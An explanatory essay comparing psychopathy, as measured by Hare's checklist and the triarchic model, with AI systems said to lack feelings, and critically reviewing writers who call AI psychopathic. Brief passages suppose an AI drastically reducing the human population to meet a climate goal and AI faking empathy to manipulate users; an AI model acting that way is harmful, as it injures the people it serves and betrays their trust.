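# Which psychopathic traits an AI without feelings would share

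## How psychologists divide psychopathy into traits

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main signs are a lack of guilt and empathy, shallow emotion, manipulation of other people and, in most accounts, impulsive and antisocial conduct. Psychologists have studied it chiefly in prisons, where it is much more common than outside, and assessments of it can affect sentencing and parole. People often say that an artificial intelligence (AI) without feelings would be a psychopath, because they think a psychopath is essentially someone who does not feel. Whether they are right depends on what other traits the disorder includes, and on whether those traits follow from a lack of feeling or only tend to accompany it in humans.

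Psychologists disagree about psychopathy, but few now treat it as a single thing that a person either has or lacks. Clinicians' ratings and questionnaires both point to several traits, each of which varies by degree and shades into ordinary personality. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy*, a 2018 paper that summarizes the evidence, therefore calls "a psychopath" technically a misnomer. The term is still used as shorthand for a person who is high on most of the traits.

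### Cleckley's portrait and two neighbouring terms

Patrick (2010), in *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy*, traces the idea of psychopathy to the French physician Philippe Pinel, who wrote of *manie sans délire*, roughly insanity without delirium. Most later accounts build on the portrait by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). At first, Cleckley's patients were charming, seemed intelligent and showed no delusions or nervousness. This appearance of health was the mask. As he got to know them, he saw that they lied for no gain, felt no remorse or shame, loved nobody, had shallow and brief feelings, and repeatedly ruined their own prospects. Few of them resembled the killers in popular films. According to Noba, which publishes psychology teaching materials, the public and experts still differ sharply in how they see psychopathy,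 with the public thinking of serious crimes and experts thinking of dispositions.

Antisocial personality disorder overlaps heavily with psychopathy but is a separate diagnosis. It comes from the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, and is based mainly on conduct. A clinician may give it to an adult who had conduct problems before the age of 15 and who meets three of seven criteria, including repeated law-breaking, deceit, impulsivity, aggressiveness and irresponsibility. Lack of remorse is only one of the seven, so a person can qualify and still feel guilty. *Monitoring the emotional facial reactions of individuals with antisocial personality disorder* claims that everyone with a psychopathic personality also has antisocial personality disorder. This fits prisoners better than it fits some of Cleckley's patients. A cold, manipulative adult who had no conduct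 problems before 15 would not qualify for the diagnosis.

"Sociopath" is not an official term today. The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, used the phrase "sociopathic personality disturbance", and some later writers reserved "sociopath" for people whose antisocial habits they attributed to upbringing rather than temperament. In everyday speech, it is a loose synonym for "psychopath". Research papers sometimes mix terms too; *Violence Under Control* (2025), for example, treats antisocial personality disorder as the scientific name for psychopathy. When reading a claim about "psychopaths", it therefore helps to check first how the researchers identified them.

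### Hare's checklist

Psychologists have mostly identified psychopaths in prisons with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating scale developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person at length, reads their files, and scores 20 items based on their whole life so far. Each item is scored 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some degree, and 2 if it clearly applies, so the maximum total is 40.

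Psychologists sort eighteen of the items into four groups called facets, and pair the facets into two factors. The table follows the groupings in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral decisions, and in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*.

| Factor | Facet | Items | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulation | 8 |
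| Factor 1 | Affective | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility for one's actions | 8 |
| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | need for stimulation or proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; parasitic way of life; lack of realistic long-term goals | 10 |
| Factor 2 | Antisocial | poor control of behaviour; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility | 10 |
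| Neither | None | promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short-term marital relationships | 4 |

"Shallow affect" means emotions that are weak, brief or put on for show. A "parasitic way of life" means living off other people by choice. "Revocation of conditional release" means breaking the terms of parole or bail, and "criminal versatility" means having a record of many different kinds of offence.

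Factor 1 can contribute at most 16 points and Factor 2 at most 20, and *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* gives the same ranges. Someone with full marks for charm, lying, guiltlessness and callousness, and nothing else, would score 16, or 20 with the two items that belong to neither factor. Full marks on only the affective facet, which most obviously concerns feeling, would come to 8 points out of 40.

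The usual cutoff score for calling a person a psychopath is 30. Some researchers hold that 25 suits European samples better, as *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity* explains. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* gives a different reason why others use about 25, which is that ratings made from files alone, without an interview, tend to be slightly low for high scorers. Neither factor is enough to reach either cutoff, even when combined with the items that belong to neither factor, because the maximum is then 20 for Factor 1 and 24 for Factor 2.

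The number of people who count as psychopaths depends heavily on the cutoff score. Among the young violent offenders in the *Facets of Psychopathy* study, 15.2 per cent counted as psychopathic at a cutoff of 25 and 4.2 per cent at 30. Psychopathy is also much rarer than antisocial personality disorder. Pauli, Ölund Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners*, rated 191 men from all seven of Sweden's high-security prisons. The men's average score was 20.7, well below both cutoffs, yet 49 per cent reported a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder.

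Some parts of the checklist were only loosely related in the Swedish sample. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the two scores rise in perfect step). The lifestyle and antisocial facets correlated at 0.70, the interpersonal and affective facets at 0.43, and the interpersonal and antisocial facets at only 0.17. So in this sample, a man's charm and lying gave very little indication of how antisocial his history was, even though both facets count towards the same total score.

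### Boldness, meanness and disinhibition

Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) proposed a second way of dividing psychopathy in *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*. They wanted to reconcile rival descriptions of the disorder, some of which focused on Cleckley's calm charmer and others on the aggressive criminal. They argued that these descriptions mix three distinct traits in different proportions.

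Boldness is social dominance, calm under stress and a taste for risk. *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* (Pasion, Cruz and Barbosa, 2018) lists optimism, persuasiveness and tolerance for uncertainty among its components. These sound more like strengths than symptoms, and researchers still argue over whether boldness belongs to psychopathy at all. Meanness is a lack of empathy and attachment joined to active exploitation of others. Someone who did not care about other people would have only part of it, because Pasion and colleagues also include predatory aggression and a sense of power through cruelty. Disinhibition is weak impulse control, poor planning and badly regulated emotion. It shows in impatience, low tolerance for frustration, impulsive aggression and vulnerability to drug and alcohol abuse.

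Patrick and colleagues proposed that a difficult temperament in childhood contributes to both meanness and disinhibition, and that a low disposition to fear contributes to both meanness and boldness. If so, meanness should correlate with each of the other two traits, while boldness and disinhibition should correlate little with each other.

Patrick wrote the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, or TriPM, to measure the traits. People rate 58 statements about themselves, such as "I don't mind if someone I dislike gets hurt", from 0 (false) to 3 (true). Nineteen statements measure boldness, 19 meanness and 20 disinhibition. Patrick took the meanness and disinhibition statements from one 415-item inventory of impulsive, aggressive and addictive behaviour, and the boldness statements from another inventory. The shared source is a reason for caution about the correlation between meanness and disinhibition,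 since statements from one inventory are likely to correlate somewhat even if the traits are unrelated.

Four sets of results are relevant to the prediction. In *As Far as the Eye Can See*, Burley, Gray and Snowden (2017) tested 102 people from a university's volunteer panel, about half of them women. Pasion and colleagues tested 104 men, 56 of them in prison. Sleep and colleagues pooled 84 studies that measured the three traits in various ways, and Pauli and colleagues report that pooled result alongside their own.

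| Source | Meanness with disinhibition | Meanness with boldness | Boldness with disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauli and colleagues, Swedish prisoners | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Pasion and colleagues, prisoners and other men | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Burley and colleagues, university panel | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Sleep and colleagues, 84 studies pooled | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

The correlations rank in the predicted order every time, but their sizes raise problems for the model. In the Swedish prisons, meanness and disinhibition correlated so strongly that they were almost one scale, while the pooled correlation between meanness and boldness is small. Boldness and disinhibition are practically unrelated, as Patrick and colleagues expected, but critics can ask why two unrelated traits should count as parts of one disorder.

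Another worry is that psychopaths will lie on questionnaires, since deceit is one of their symptoms. Lowman, Patrick and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, checked this in ten Italian prisons by having 49 case managers rate prisoners on short descriptions of the three traits. For the 322 prisoners in the final analysis, the staff ratings agreed well with the prisoners' own answers on boldness and disinhibition and less well on meanness. Lowman and colleagues add that psychopathic people are generally able and willing to describe themselves accurately when the research is confidential and their answers have no consequences, which is not the case at a parole hearing.

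### How the two models fit together

Pauli and colleagues gave the same 191 men both instruments, so their results show which parts of one match which parts of the other.

| PCL-R score | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal facet | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Affective facet | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Lifestyle facet | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Antisocial facet | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
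| Total | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Because the three triarchic traits overlap, Pauli and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate what each trait contributes when the other two are held constant. This produced a clearer pattern. Boldness was associated with the interpersonal facet and, more weakly, with the antisocial one. Meanness was associated only with the affective facet, and disinhibition with the lifestyle and antisocial facets. Roughly, boldness and meanness correspond to the two halves of Factor 1, and disinhibition corresponds to Factor 2.

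The translation is rough. The three traits together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in lifestyle scores and 48 per cent in antisocial scores, but only 7 per cent in interpersonal scores and 9 per cent in affective scores. Scores on the two instruments therefore correspond fairly well for impulsive and antisocial behaviour, but hardly at all for charm, deceitfulness and coldness. The gap has some methodological explanations. A rater scored one instrument and the men themselves scored the other, only one person rated each man, and the interpersonal items were the least consistent with one another of the four groups. Pauli and colleagues also warn that when two scales overlap as much as meanness and disinhibition did, it is hard to interpret what is left of one after holding the other constant. Even so, a comparison between an unfeeling machine and a psychopath mainly concerns Factor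 1, where a high score on one instrument is a poor guide to the score on the other.

The earlier prison studies that Pauli and colleagues summarise found a similar pattern, though the correlations differed in size. Wall and colleagues tested 152 inmates and found that boldness correlated only with the interpersonal facet, at 0.29, and that meanness correlated with the affective facet at 0.31. A study of 99 offenders that used a shorter version of the checklist found 0.21 and 0.35 for the same two correlations. Yoon and colleagues found no relation between boldness and any facet, while meanness and disinhibition each correlated with the affective facet at 0.26. Disinhibition was linked to Factor 2 in every sample, but boldness was not always linked to the interpersonal facet.

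Pauli and colleagues also gave the Swedish prisoners a personality test that includes neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood. Boldness correlated with low neuroticism (−0.51). Disinhibition correlated with somewhat higher neuroticism (0.26), and the relation grew stronger once the other traits were held constant. The disinhibited prisoners reported more unpleasant emotion than the others and less control over it, which runs against the idea that psychopathy is simply a shortage of feeling.

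### Two kinds of empathy

"Lack of empathy" appears in both models, and it can mean lacking either of two abilities. Affective empathy is sharing or being moved by what another person feels. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, without necessarily sharing it. A nurse who stays calm while seeing that a patient is frightened is using cognitive empathy, and so is a swindler who sees that a widow is lonely. Callousness, in the affective facet, is mostly a lack of affective empathy, but the charm and manipulation in the interpersonal facet would be hard to manage without some cognitive empathy.

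Researchers can measure the two kinds of empathy separately, as *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023) does, but much other work uses one combined score. Pauli and colleagues found a very strong correlation of −0.72 between meanness and the total score on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a 28-item empathy questionnaire. That total combines a habit of taking other people's perspective, concern for people in trouble, one's own distress in tense situations, and a tendency to be absorbed by characters in fiction. It therefore can't show whether the mean prisoners could not work out what others felt or worked it out and did not care. Even the perspective items measure how often people try to see another's side, so a low score could come from someone who is good at it but seldom tries.

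The distinction also matters for boldness. In earlier studies that Pauli and colleagues cite, bold people scored low specifically on personal distress in tense social situations. A calm nurse fits this profile as much as a psychopath does, and a combined empathy score would make both look a little colder than they are.

### Is crime part of the disorder or a result of it?

Five of the checklist's items make up the antisocial facet, and three of those (juvenile delinquency, revoked release and criminal versatility) largely describe a criminal record. Psychologists have argued for over twenty years about whether such items belong there.

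David Cooke and Christine Michie started the argument in 2001 by proposing a shorter model. They dropped the antisocial facet and the two items that belong to no facet, which left 13 of the 20 items. These formed three factors, matching the interpersonal, affective and lifestyle facets, and Cooke and Michie argued that these factors were the personality disorder. In 2004 they went further, with Hart and Clark, and described antisocial behaviour as a consequence of the three factors.

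Neumann, Vitacco, Hare and colleagues (2005), in *Reconstruing the reconstruction of psychopathy*, objected that the data could not support this. Cooke and colleagues had measured everything at one time. If cold people tend to have long criminal records, coldness may have led to the crimes, years among criminals may have hardened the person, or something else may have caused both. A single round of measurement cannot distinguish these possibilities. Neumann and colleagues showed that a four-factor model that included antisocial tendencies was equally viable. The objection is sound, but the equal fit of their own model does not show that antisocial behaviour belongs to the disorder either. Defenders of the four facets have since pointed to twin studies in which one genetic factor influenced all four, and to the amount of antisocial behaviour in Cleckley's case histories.

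The dispute mattered in practice in Britain, where a government programme for people with "dangerous and severe personality disorder" used the PCL-R as a main way to select participants. Its criteria required a functional link between a person's disorder and their risk of future crime. Cooke, Michie and Skeem (2007), in *Understanding the structure of the Psychopathy Checklist*, pointed out that the checklist confounds personality disorder with criminal behaviour. A score that already counts past crimes may predict later crimes only because past crimes predict later ones. *Psychopathic personality*, a 2011 review, lends this some support because it reports that most of the checklist's power to predict violence comes from Factor 2.

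In *Is Criminal Behavior a Central Component of Psychopathy?*, Skeem and Cooke (2010) turned this into a general complaint. They argued that the success of the PCL-R had led the field to confuse the checklist with the condition it measures. Hare and Neumann replied in the same journal. They distinguished criminality, which depends on the law and on getting caught, from antisociality, a lasting tendency to break social rules and violate other people's rights, and considered only antisociality part of psychopathy. In a statement quoted in The Georgia Straight's *UBC psychopathy expert Robert Hare responds to academic criticism over lawsuit threat*, Hare also explicitly denied that he and Neumann had ever considered criminal behaviour essential.

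The scoring partly supports both sides. Someone without a criminal record, who scores 0 on the three items most closely tied to one, can still reach 34, so a high score does not require crime. But two people with the same character can differ by six points because the police caught only one of them, and that is enough to move a person across the cutoff. Skeem and Cooke seem to have the stronger case about the checklist, though Hare and Neumann's distinction is still a good one about the concept.

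Jarrett (2010), in *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*, reported that the Skeem and Cooke article had gone unpublished since 2007 because of libel threats from Hare's lawyers. Hare said that he threatened to sue only after he and Neumann had tried to settle the matter by discussion, and that the article misrepresented their work. He did not sue.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question, though most of it keeps four components. *Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness* (February 2025) gives a practical reason for keeping four. When crime has its own facet, researchers can see whether the other facets relate to aggression independently of it. The triarchic questionnaire's three-part structure had never fitted the answers well. Pauli and colleagues found an inadequate fit in their prisoners, and Roy and colleagues had proposed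 seven factors instead. Patrick replied to Roy and colleagues that the scales should be judged by how they relate to other measures. *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (November 2025) reports that four factors with one overarching factor above them fitted acceptably both in the community and in prison. The overarching factor accounted for most of the variance in each of the four, which is evidence that the traits tend to occur together in people but doesn't show why.

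Two papers from February 2026 show how much still depends on the starting definition. *The parent-rated short version of the proposed specifiers for conduct disorder* reports four components under one overarching factor in Chinese preschoolers, but one of those components is conduct disorder itself, so the result could hardly have excluded antisocial behaviour. *Validation of the Psychopathic Processing and Personality Assessment in the Czech Republic* compares the four-facet and triarchic accounts and interprets the triarchic one as disinhibition combined with either meanness or boldness, so a cold person with good impulse control would not count as a psychopath under it.

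The "core" of psychopathy can mean several things. Many researchers use the word for Factor 1, because it holds the features that set psychopaths apart from other offenders. The core could also be whatever correlates most strongly with the total score. Among the Swedish prisoners that was the lifestyle facet, at 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the affective facet and 0.59 for the interpersonal facet, partly because the lifestyle facet has an extra item. Cooke and Michie meant the traits that produce the rest. A being with no guilt and no affective empathy would have a large part of the core in the first sense, however it behaved. To judge whether it had the core in Cooke and Michie's sense, we would need to know something that correlations among prisoners cannot show, which is whether missing feelings lead to exploitation and crime, and whether they would do so in something with no temperament,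 childhood or criminal companions.

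## What people mean when they call an unfeeling AI a psychopath

The comparison between AI and psychopaths appears mostly in newspaper essays and short articles, whose writers seldom say which psychopathic traits they mean. The legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) examines the comparison at length in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* and lists several of the headlines, including "Artificial Psychopathy" and one about an AI called Norman, "the world's first psychopath AI". Some writers say "sociopath" instead. Writers also disagree about what is wrong with the machine. Some say it has no emotion to restrain it, and others say it does not understand what it is doing or that it fakes emotions.

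### The published statements

By 2010, the comparison between unfeeling machines and psychopaths had appeared in the philosophy of robotics, in an argument about robots for health care, elderly care and war. On this argument, robots lack consciousness, mental states and feelings, so engineers could at most program them to follow moral rules. If moral judgment depends on emotion, such robots would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. The proposed remedy was to give robots the appearance of emotion. The reasoning was that people cannot observe one another's feelings directly, and human morality already relies on how others seem, so a robot that learned to appear to have feelings might be moral enough for people to live with.

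Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, also starts from missing emotion. In a 2023 essay, published in Fortune as *Neuroscientist who studies how the brain learns information explains why A.I. would...*, he defines the perfect psychopath as a mind without emotion, empathy or a moral compass. He imagines an AI with the power to solve the climate crisis, which might start by drastically reducing the human population because it has no aversion to causing harm. He had been relaxed about AI as an adviser, but became worried at the prospect of systems that could make payments, prescribe drugs or run infrastructure by themselves. His example depends on that power and a carelessly stated goal as well as missing emotion, so an equally unfeeling AI told to summarise climate research would not pose the same danger.

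Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks AI lacks the consciousness it would need to avoid being sociopathic. In a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay quoted by Futurism, he argues that consciousness evolved as part of what makes us an empathetic species, and that without it we would all be sociopaths. But human psychopaths are conscious, so a lack of consciousness can't explain their psychopathy, and a conscious AI could turn out the same way. Graziano proposes testing whether a computer can tell if it is talking to a person or to another computer, but a swindler would pass that test easily, so passing it would not rule out psychopathy.

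*All AI's Are Psychopaths* (2020), a Mind Matters article by the software architect Brendan Dixon, says little about emotion. Dixon says that we sometimes call people psychopaths when they cannot understand the implications of moral choices, and that AI cannot understand them either. He cites a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which an AI system answered about 90 per cent of questions about what was in a simple scene but only 10 per cent of those about cause and effect. These figures are now old. More importantly, psychopaths usually know quite well what will follow from a lie or a blow, so a system that does not know is more like a small child. Dixon adds that AI has no conscience, which does match an item on Hare's checklist, lack of remorse or guilt.

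Later writers have been more concerned with pretence. In a 2024 essay republished by the South African site Stuff, a professor of philosophy at Göttingen set out three conditions for real empathy. The empathiser must feel what the other person's emotion is like, must feel it because the other person does and in a way that suits the other's situation better than their own, and must be aware that the feeling concerns someone else. On this account, AI resembles a psychopath because it feels nothing, and so fails the first condition, but can still recognise emotion from faces, voices and bodily signals and imitate a sympathetic reply, which its makers can use to sell products or win votes. Unlike most of the other writers, the professor also notes that psychopaths choose their own purposes, while designers choose the purposes of an AI.

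The machine that this 2024 essay describes as psychopathic is much the same as the one recommended in the 2010 argument as a cure for psychopathic robots. Both appear to have feelings without having them. People who agree that "AI is psychopathic" may therefore disagree about whether engineers should make it display more feeling or less.

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, is among those who distrust an AI's displays of empathy. He writes that a psychopath imitates empathy to gain a victim's trust, then exploits the victim without regret or shame. He argues that an AI's empathy would be just as artificial, because only a creature with a central nervous system can know what suffering is. He concludes that AI will always be "one processing cycle away" from turning psychopathic, since software can drop a rule in an instant and a body cannot drop its evolved responses.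 But psychopaths also have central nervous systems, so having one does not guarantee a conscience, even if it may be necessary for one.

The mildest statement comes from finance. In *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, Lo and Ross (2024) ask whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could advise people on their savings, and call such a model "inherently sociopathic" compared with a typical human. They mean that it cannot perceive the world with empathy, that its emotion is a shallow simulation, and that it is glib, able to argue either side of a question because neither side matters to it. Glibness is on the checklist, in the same item as superficial charm. Lo and Ross also claim that the model lacks a "theory of mind", a working picture of what others feel and want. That would be a lack of cognitive empathy, which psychopaths mostly retain, so on this point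 their LLM is less like a psychopath than they suggest.

They do not find the lack very alarming. The mathematical models that fund managers rely on represent human emotion only as a number for risk, and nobody minds. An adviser would cause trouble if it gave good and bad advice in the same pleasant tone, or if it could offer no support to a client who was about to sell everything in a falling market. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Lo plans to add modules for human-like empathy, humility and fairness to a model of his own.

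From a similar starting point, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable, University of Southern California) makes the broader claim that AI agents are "by their very nature sociopathic" because they feel nothing. Teaching them to perform sympathy would not change this, since human sociopaths perform it too. AI would be worse in one respect, because human sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves. Crable describes a remedy by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who wants to give machines internal quantities that represent their own health. Good actions would keep these in balance and bad actions would upset them. Damasio adds that the machine must plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. The remedy depends mostly on this condition, because a machine that protected only its own health would gain self-concern, which psychopaths already have plenty of.

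Few of these writers apply either model of psychopathy in detail. The table below places the traits they mention where they fit best. "Part of meanness" means indifference to others without active exploitation.

| Source | Traits named | PCL-R facet | Triarchic trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of robotics, 2010 | no emotion behind the moral rules | affective | part of meanness |
| Dixon, in Mind Matters | no grasp of moral consequences; no conscience | affective, for conscience only | part of meanness |
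| Graziano, in Futurism | no consciousness, so no empathy | affective | part of meanness |
| Thierry, in Fortune | no emotion, empathy or moral compass | affective | part of meanness |
| Göttingen essay, in Stuff | no empathy; imitation of it; manipulation | affective, interpersonal | meanness, with the designers' purposes |
| Lo and Ross | no empathy; shallow simulated emotion; glibness | affective, interpersonal | part of meanness |
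| Stewart | false empathy; exploitation; no regret or shame | affective, interpersonal | meanness |
| Crable | no feeling for others; no fear for itself | affective | part of meanness; the fearless side of boldness |
| Nerantzi | no moral emotions; false empathy; manipulation; sound reasoning about means | affective, interpersonal | meanness |

Every row of the table includes something from the affective facet, and five of the nine include nothing else. No row includes disinhibition or anything from the lifestyle and antisocial facets, such as boredom, debts or a juvenile record. Factor 1 alone cannot bring anyone to either cutoff, so a being with all the traits in the table and no others would not count as a psychopath on the checklist. The comparison still has some value, because much of what strikes people as psychopathic is in Factor 1. But research on people who passed the cutoff is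 about people who also have many traits that no one here attributes to a machine.

### Nerantzi's two shared properties

Nerantzi opens with Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner and diagnosed psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model would be in a similar position, since its only exposure to grief is through text. She does not take the likeness literally, because psychopaths are human and conscious, whereas there is not enough evidence that AI is conscious or sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain). An AI agent also has autonomy only in a limited sense. It selects actions to pursue goals that someone else has set, and it cannot reconsider those goals.

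In her view, both lack moral emotions and are instrumentally rational, which means they can find suitable means to their ends. She calls them "amoral calculators".

Nerantzi draws her evidence on moral emotions from psychology. People help others partly out of compassion, and refrain from harming them partly to avoid guilt. In the 1990s, James Blair and colleagues found that psychopaths tend not to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a child, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. When asked why it is wrong to make a child cry, some said it was not socially acceptable. Nerantzi also cites work linking psychopathic traits to weak affective empathy and largely intact cognitive empathy, and brain research on a network of regions involved in both moral feeling and moral judgment.

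However, she counts many emotions as moral, including guilt, shame, compassion and love, as well as anger and disgust at what other people do. Psychopaths can get angry, though one could answer that anger over failed plans is not moral anger. Even so, "no moral emotions" describes psychopaths accurately only if it refers mainly to guilt, remorse and compassion, and only as a matter of degree.

The lack of guilt also has different causes in the two cases. A psychopath is sentient and could in principle feel guilt, but does not because of some disorder. An AI lacks guilt because it is not sentient and so has no feelings of any kind. Nerantzi cites a 2016 study by Brislin and colleagues that makes the two cases slightly more alike. In it, psychopathic people tolerated more pain than others, and their tolerance was related to callousness. The two cases still differ greatly, because someone who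 tolerates pain well does feel it and knows from experience roughly what he is doing to somebody else.

On rationality, she points out that psychopaths are not deluded and know what they are doing, which is why the law rarely treats them as insane. Her model of AI is the "rational agent" from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. This agent takes in information about its surroundings and picks the action with the best expected outcome for its goal. *Homo economicus*, the perfectly calculating individual of economic theory, connects psychopaths to AI agents, since other writers have likened it to both.

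She therefore limits the comparison to one kind of psychopath. People who score high on both factors of the PCL-R act on impulse, get bored and lose their tempers, which a rational agent does not do. The subclinical psychopath is a better match, with an equally high Factor 1 score but only a mildly raised Factor 2 score. Researchers have looked for this type mostly in offices. The limit is sensible, but it also restricts which evidence can be applied to AI. Most of what psychologists know about the harm psychopaths do comes from prisoners, many of them high on Factor 2, the half of the checklist that best predicts violence. Someone who likens AI to the calm, calculating type cannot use the crimes of the impulsive type as evidence of what AI would do.

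Nerantzi writes that psychopaths and AI agents both calculate "their own interest". Her own description of AI does not support this, because an agent that works towards goals it was given is selfish only if somebody gives it a selfish goal. A psychopath wants money, status or excitement for himself, and the rational-agent design does not include such wants. Both are indifferent to others, but self-interest seems to belong only to the psychopath.

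Nerantzi's account of emotion is also in some tension with her account of reasoning. To show that emotions help people decide, she describes Damasio's patient Elliot, a businessman who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery to remove it. He could no longer settle trivial questions such as when to see a doctor, and he grew impatient and took foolish risks. If numbness ruins human decisions, it is not obvious why psychopaths should be good at calculating. Nerantzi can reply that psychopaths lack only the moral emotions and keep those that make ordinary choices possible. That reply works for psychopaths but not for an AI, which has no emotions of either kind and still chooses without difficulty. Something else in the machine does what emotion does in human choice, which is a reason to hesitate before applying any finding about missing emotion in people to AI.

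### Blame

The second half of Nerantzi's paper is about responsibility. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether psychopaths are to blame for what they do. Those who would excuse them say that a person responds to moral reasons only if he can feel their force, and that it is unfair to blame someone who can't. Their opponents answer that a psychopath who sees that an act will injure you, and doesn't count that as a reason against it, has shown the attitude that deserves blame. Criminal law mostly supports the view that psychopaths are responsible, because the test is whether the defendant knew what he was doing and could choose, and psychopaths meet both conditions.

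Most legal and philosophical writers deny that an AI can be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions and partly because punishment means nothing to something that cannot suffer. A minority would allow criminal responsibility for AI in principle, usually by analogy with companies, which some legal systems already convict.

Nerantzi asks for consistency between the debates about blaming psychopaths and blaming AI. If missing moral emotions are a good reason not to blame a machine, they give us some reason to reconsider how we treat psychopaths. If we are right to hold psychopaths responsible, missing moral emotions cannot by themselves exempt an AI. An AI might still be exempt because it lacks other properties, such as consciousness and the capacity to suffer. Nerantzi does not choose between the two positions, but she thinks the choice depends on whether criminal law should state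 the truth about who is blameworthy or mainly secure social cooperation.

This part of the paper is more convincing than its use of the comparison as a warning. The argument requires only one shared property and a demand for equal treatment, and it would be valid even if unfeeling machines never harmed anyone.

### From psychopathy to AI design

Nerantzi also cites a 2022 proposal that engineers should understand psychopathy well enough to avoid building it into advanced AI. The proposal covers the whole disorder, unlike the statements in the table. It uses the triarchic model to describe psychopathy in general, then traces each of the two PCL-R factors to one main peculiarity in how psychopaths think or learn.

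The peculiarity for Factor 1 is that psychopaths do not automatically take other people's perspective. Drayton and colleagues (2018) showed 106 men in a high-security prison scenes containing dots and a human figure, and asked how many dots either they or the figure could see. Most people are slower to report their own view when the figure sees fewer dots than they do, because they register the figure's view without meaning to. Men with higher PCL-R scores showed less of this slowing. The opposite effect, in which a person's own view interferes with reporting the figure's, was as strong in psychopaths as in the others. According to the proposal, it follows that most people cannot help noticing how their actions look to others, while a psychopath can notice it when that is useful and disregard it otherwise.

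For Factor 2, the proposal relies on a 2004 experiment by Blair and colleagues. Eight numbers appeared on a screen ten times each, in random order, and participants could press a key or let each number pass. Pressing for four of the numbers won between 1 and 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Psychopaths learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the other participants did, but they kept pressing for the losing numbers far more often, and larger losses did not make them stop sooner. The proposal connects this with their disregard for rules, since societies enforce most rules by punishing people who break them and seldom reward people for obeying.

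The paper advises engineers never to build an AI agent that lacks automatic perspective-taking or cannot learn from punishment. In practice, an agent should have a model that predicts how each possible action would affect other people, and these predictions should influence its choice every time, with no option to switch them off.

Perspective-taking alone would do little to protect people. It is a form of cognitive empathy, and an agent that constantly tracked what people believed and wanted would be well equipped to deceive them. The protection in this design comes from requiring the agent to count predicted harms to people against an action and predicted benefits in its favor, and to give both enough weight. An engineer could impose that requirement without referring to psychopaths.

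A lack of feelings would not by itself stop an AI from learning from punishment. A learning program adjusts to a loss of 2,000 points because the number goes into its calculations, whether or not anything hurts. Many such programs combine gains and losses in one score, and the proposal acknowledges that the lesson for current methods is unclear. Blair and colleagues' findings can also be read in several ways. The men may have been poor at learning from losses, been less bothered by them, or enjoyed pressing the key more than they cared about points. On the last two readings, nothing was wrong with their ability to learn.

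The proposal also wrongly equates disinhibition with low neuroticism. In the Swedish prison results, disinhibition was associated with higher neuroticism, so an engineer who tried to prevent disinhibition by making a system more anxious would have the relation backwards.

### The alarming argument

Behind the more worried statements there is a short argument that hardly anyone writes out. Crable comes closest to giving all of it.

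1. The AI has no feelings.
2. A person without feelings is a psychopath.
3. Psychopaths are dangerous because they lack those feelings.
4. So the AI is dangerous.

Line 1 is about the machine and is true by assumption for an AI without feelings. Lines 2 and 3 are claims about human traits, which only evidence about people can support. Line 4 is about the machine again, and it follows only on the unstated premise that a lack of feeling has the same effect in a machine as in a person.

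Line 2 is false as it stands. Psychopaths have a shortage of certain feelings, but a person can have a shortage of feeling without being a psychopath. Elliot went numb and became indecisive and rash, but there is no cruelty or manipulation in the account of him. A more plausible version of line 2 is that a person without guilt, compassion or affective empathy has the affective part of psychopathy. This version still covers the AI, since an AI with no feelings has none of those.

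The repair creates a problem later in the argument. The AI in line 1 also lacks greed, spite, boredom, resentment and the wish to be admired. Psychopaths have many of these, and some of them may be what makes a lack of guilt dangerous. If guilt works like a brake, losing it is dangerous in someone with a motive to do harm, and much less so in someone without one. So "because" in line 3 could mean that lacking these feelings causes harm by itself, or that it fails to prevent harm that has another cause. Line 4 follows directly only from the first meaning. On the second, anyone defending line 4 has to explain what would push an AI without human-like wants towards hurting people.

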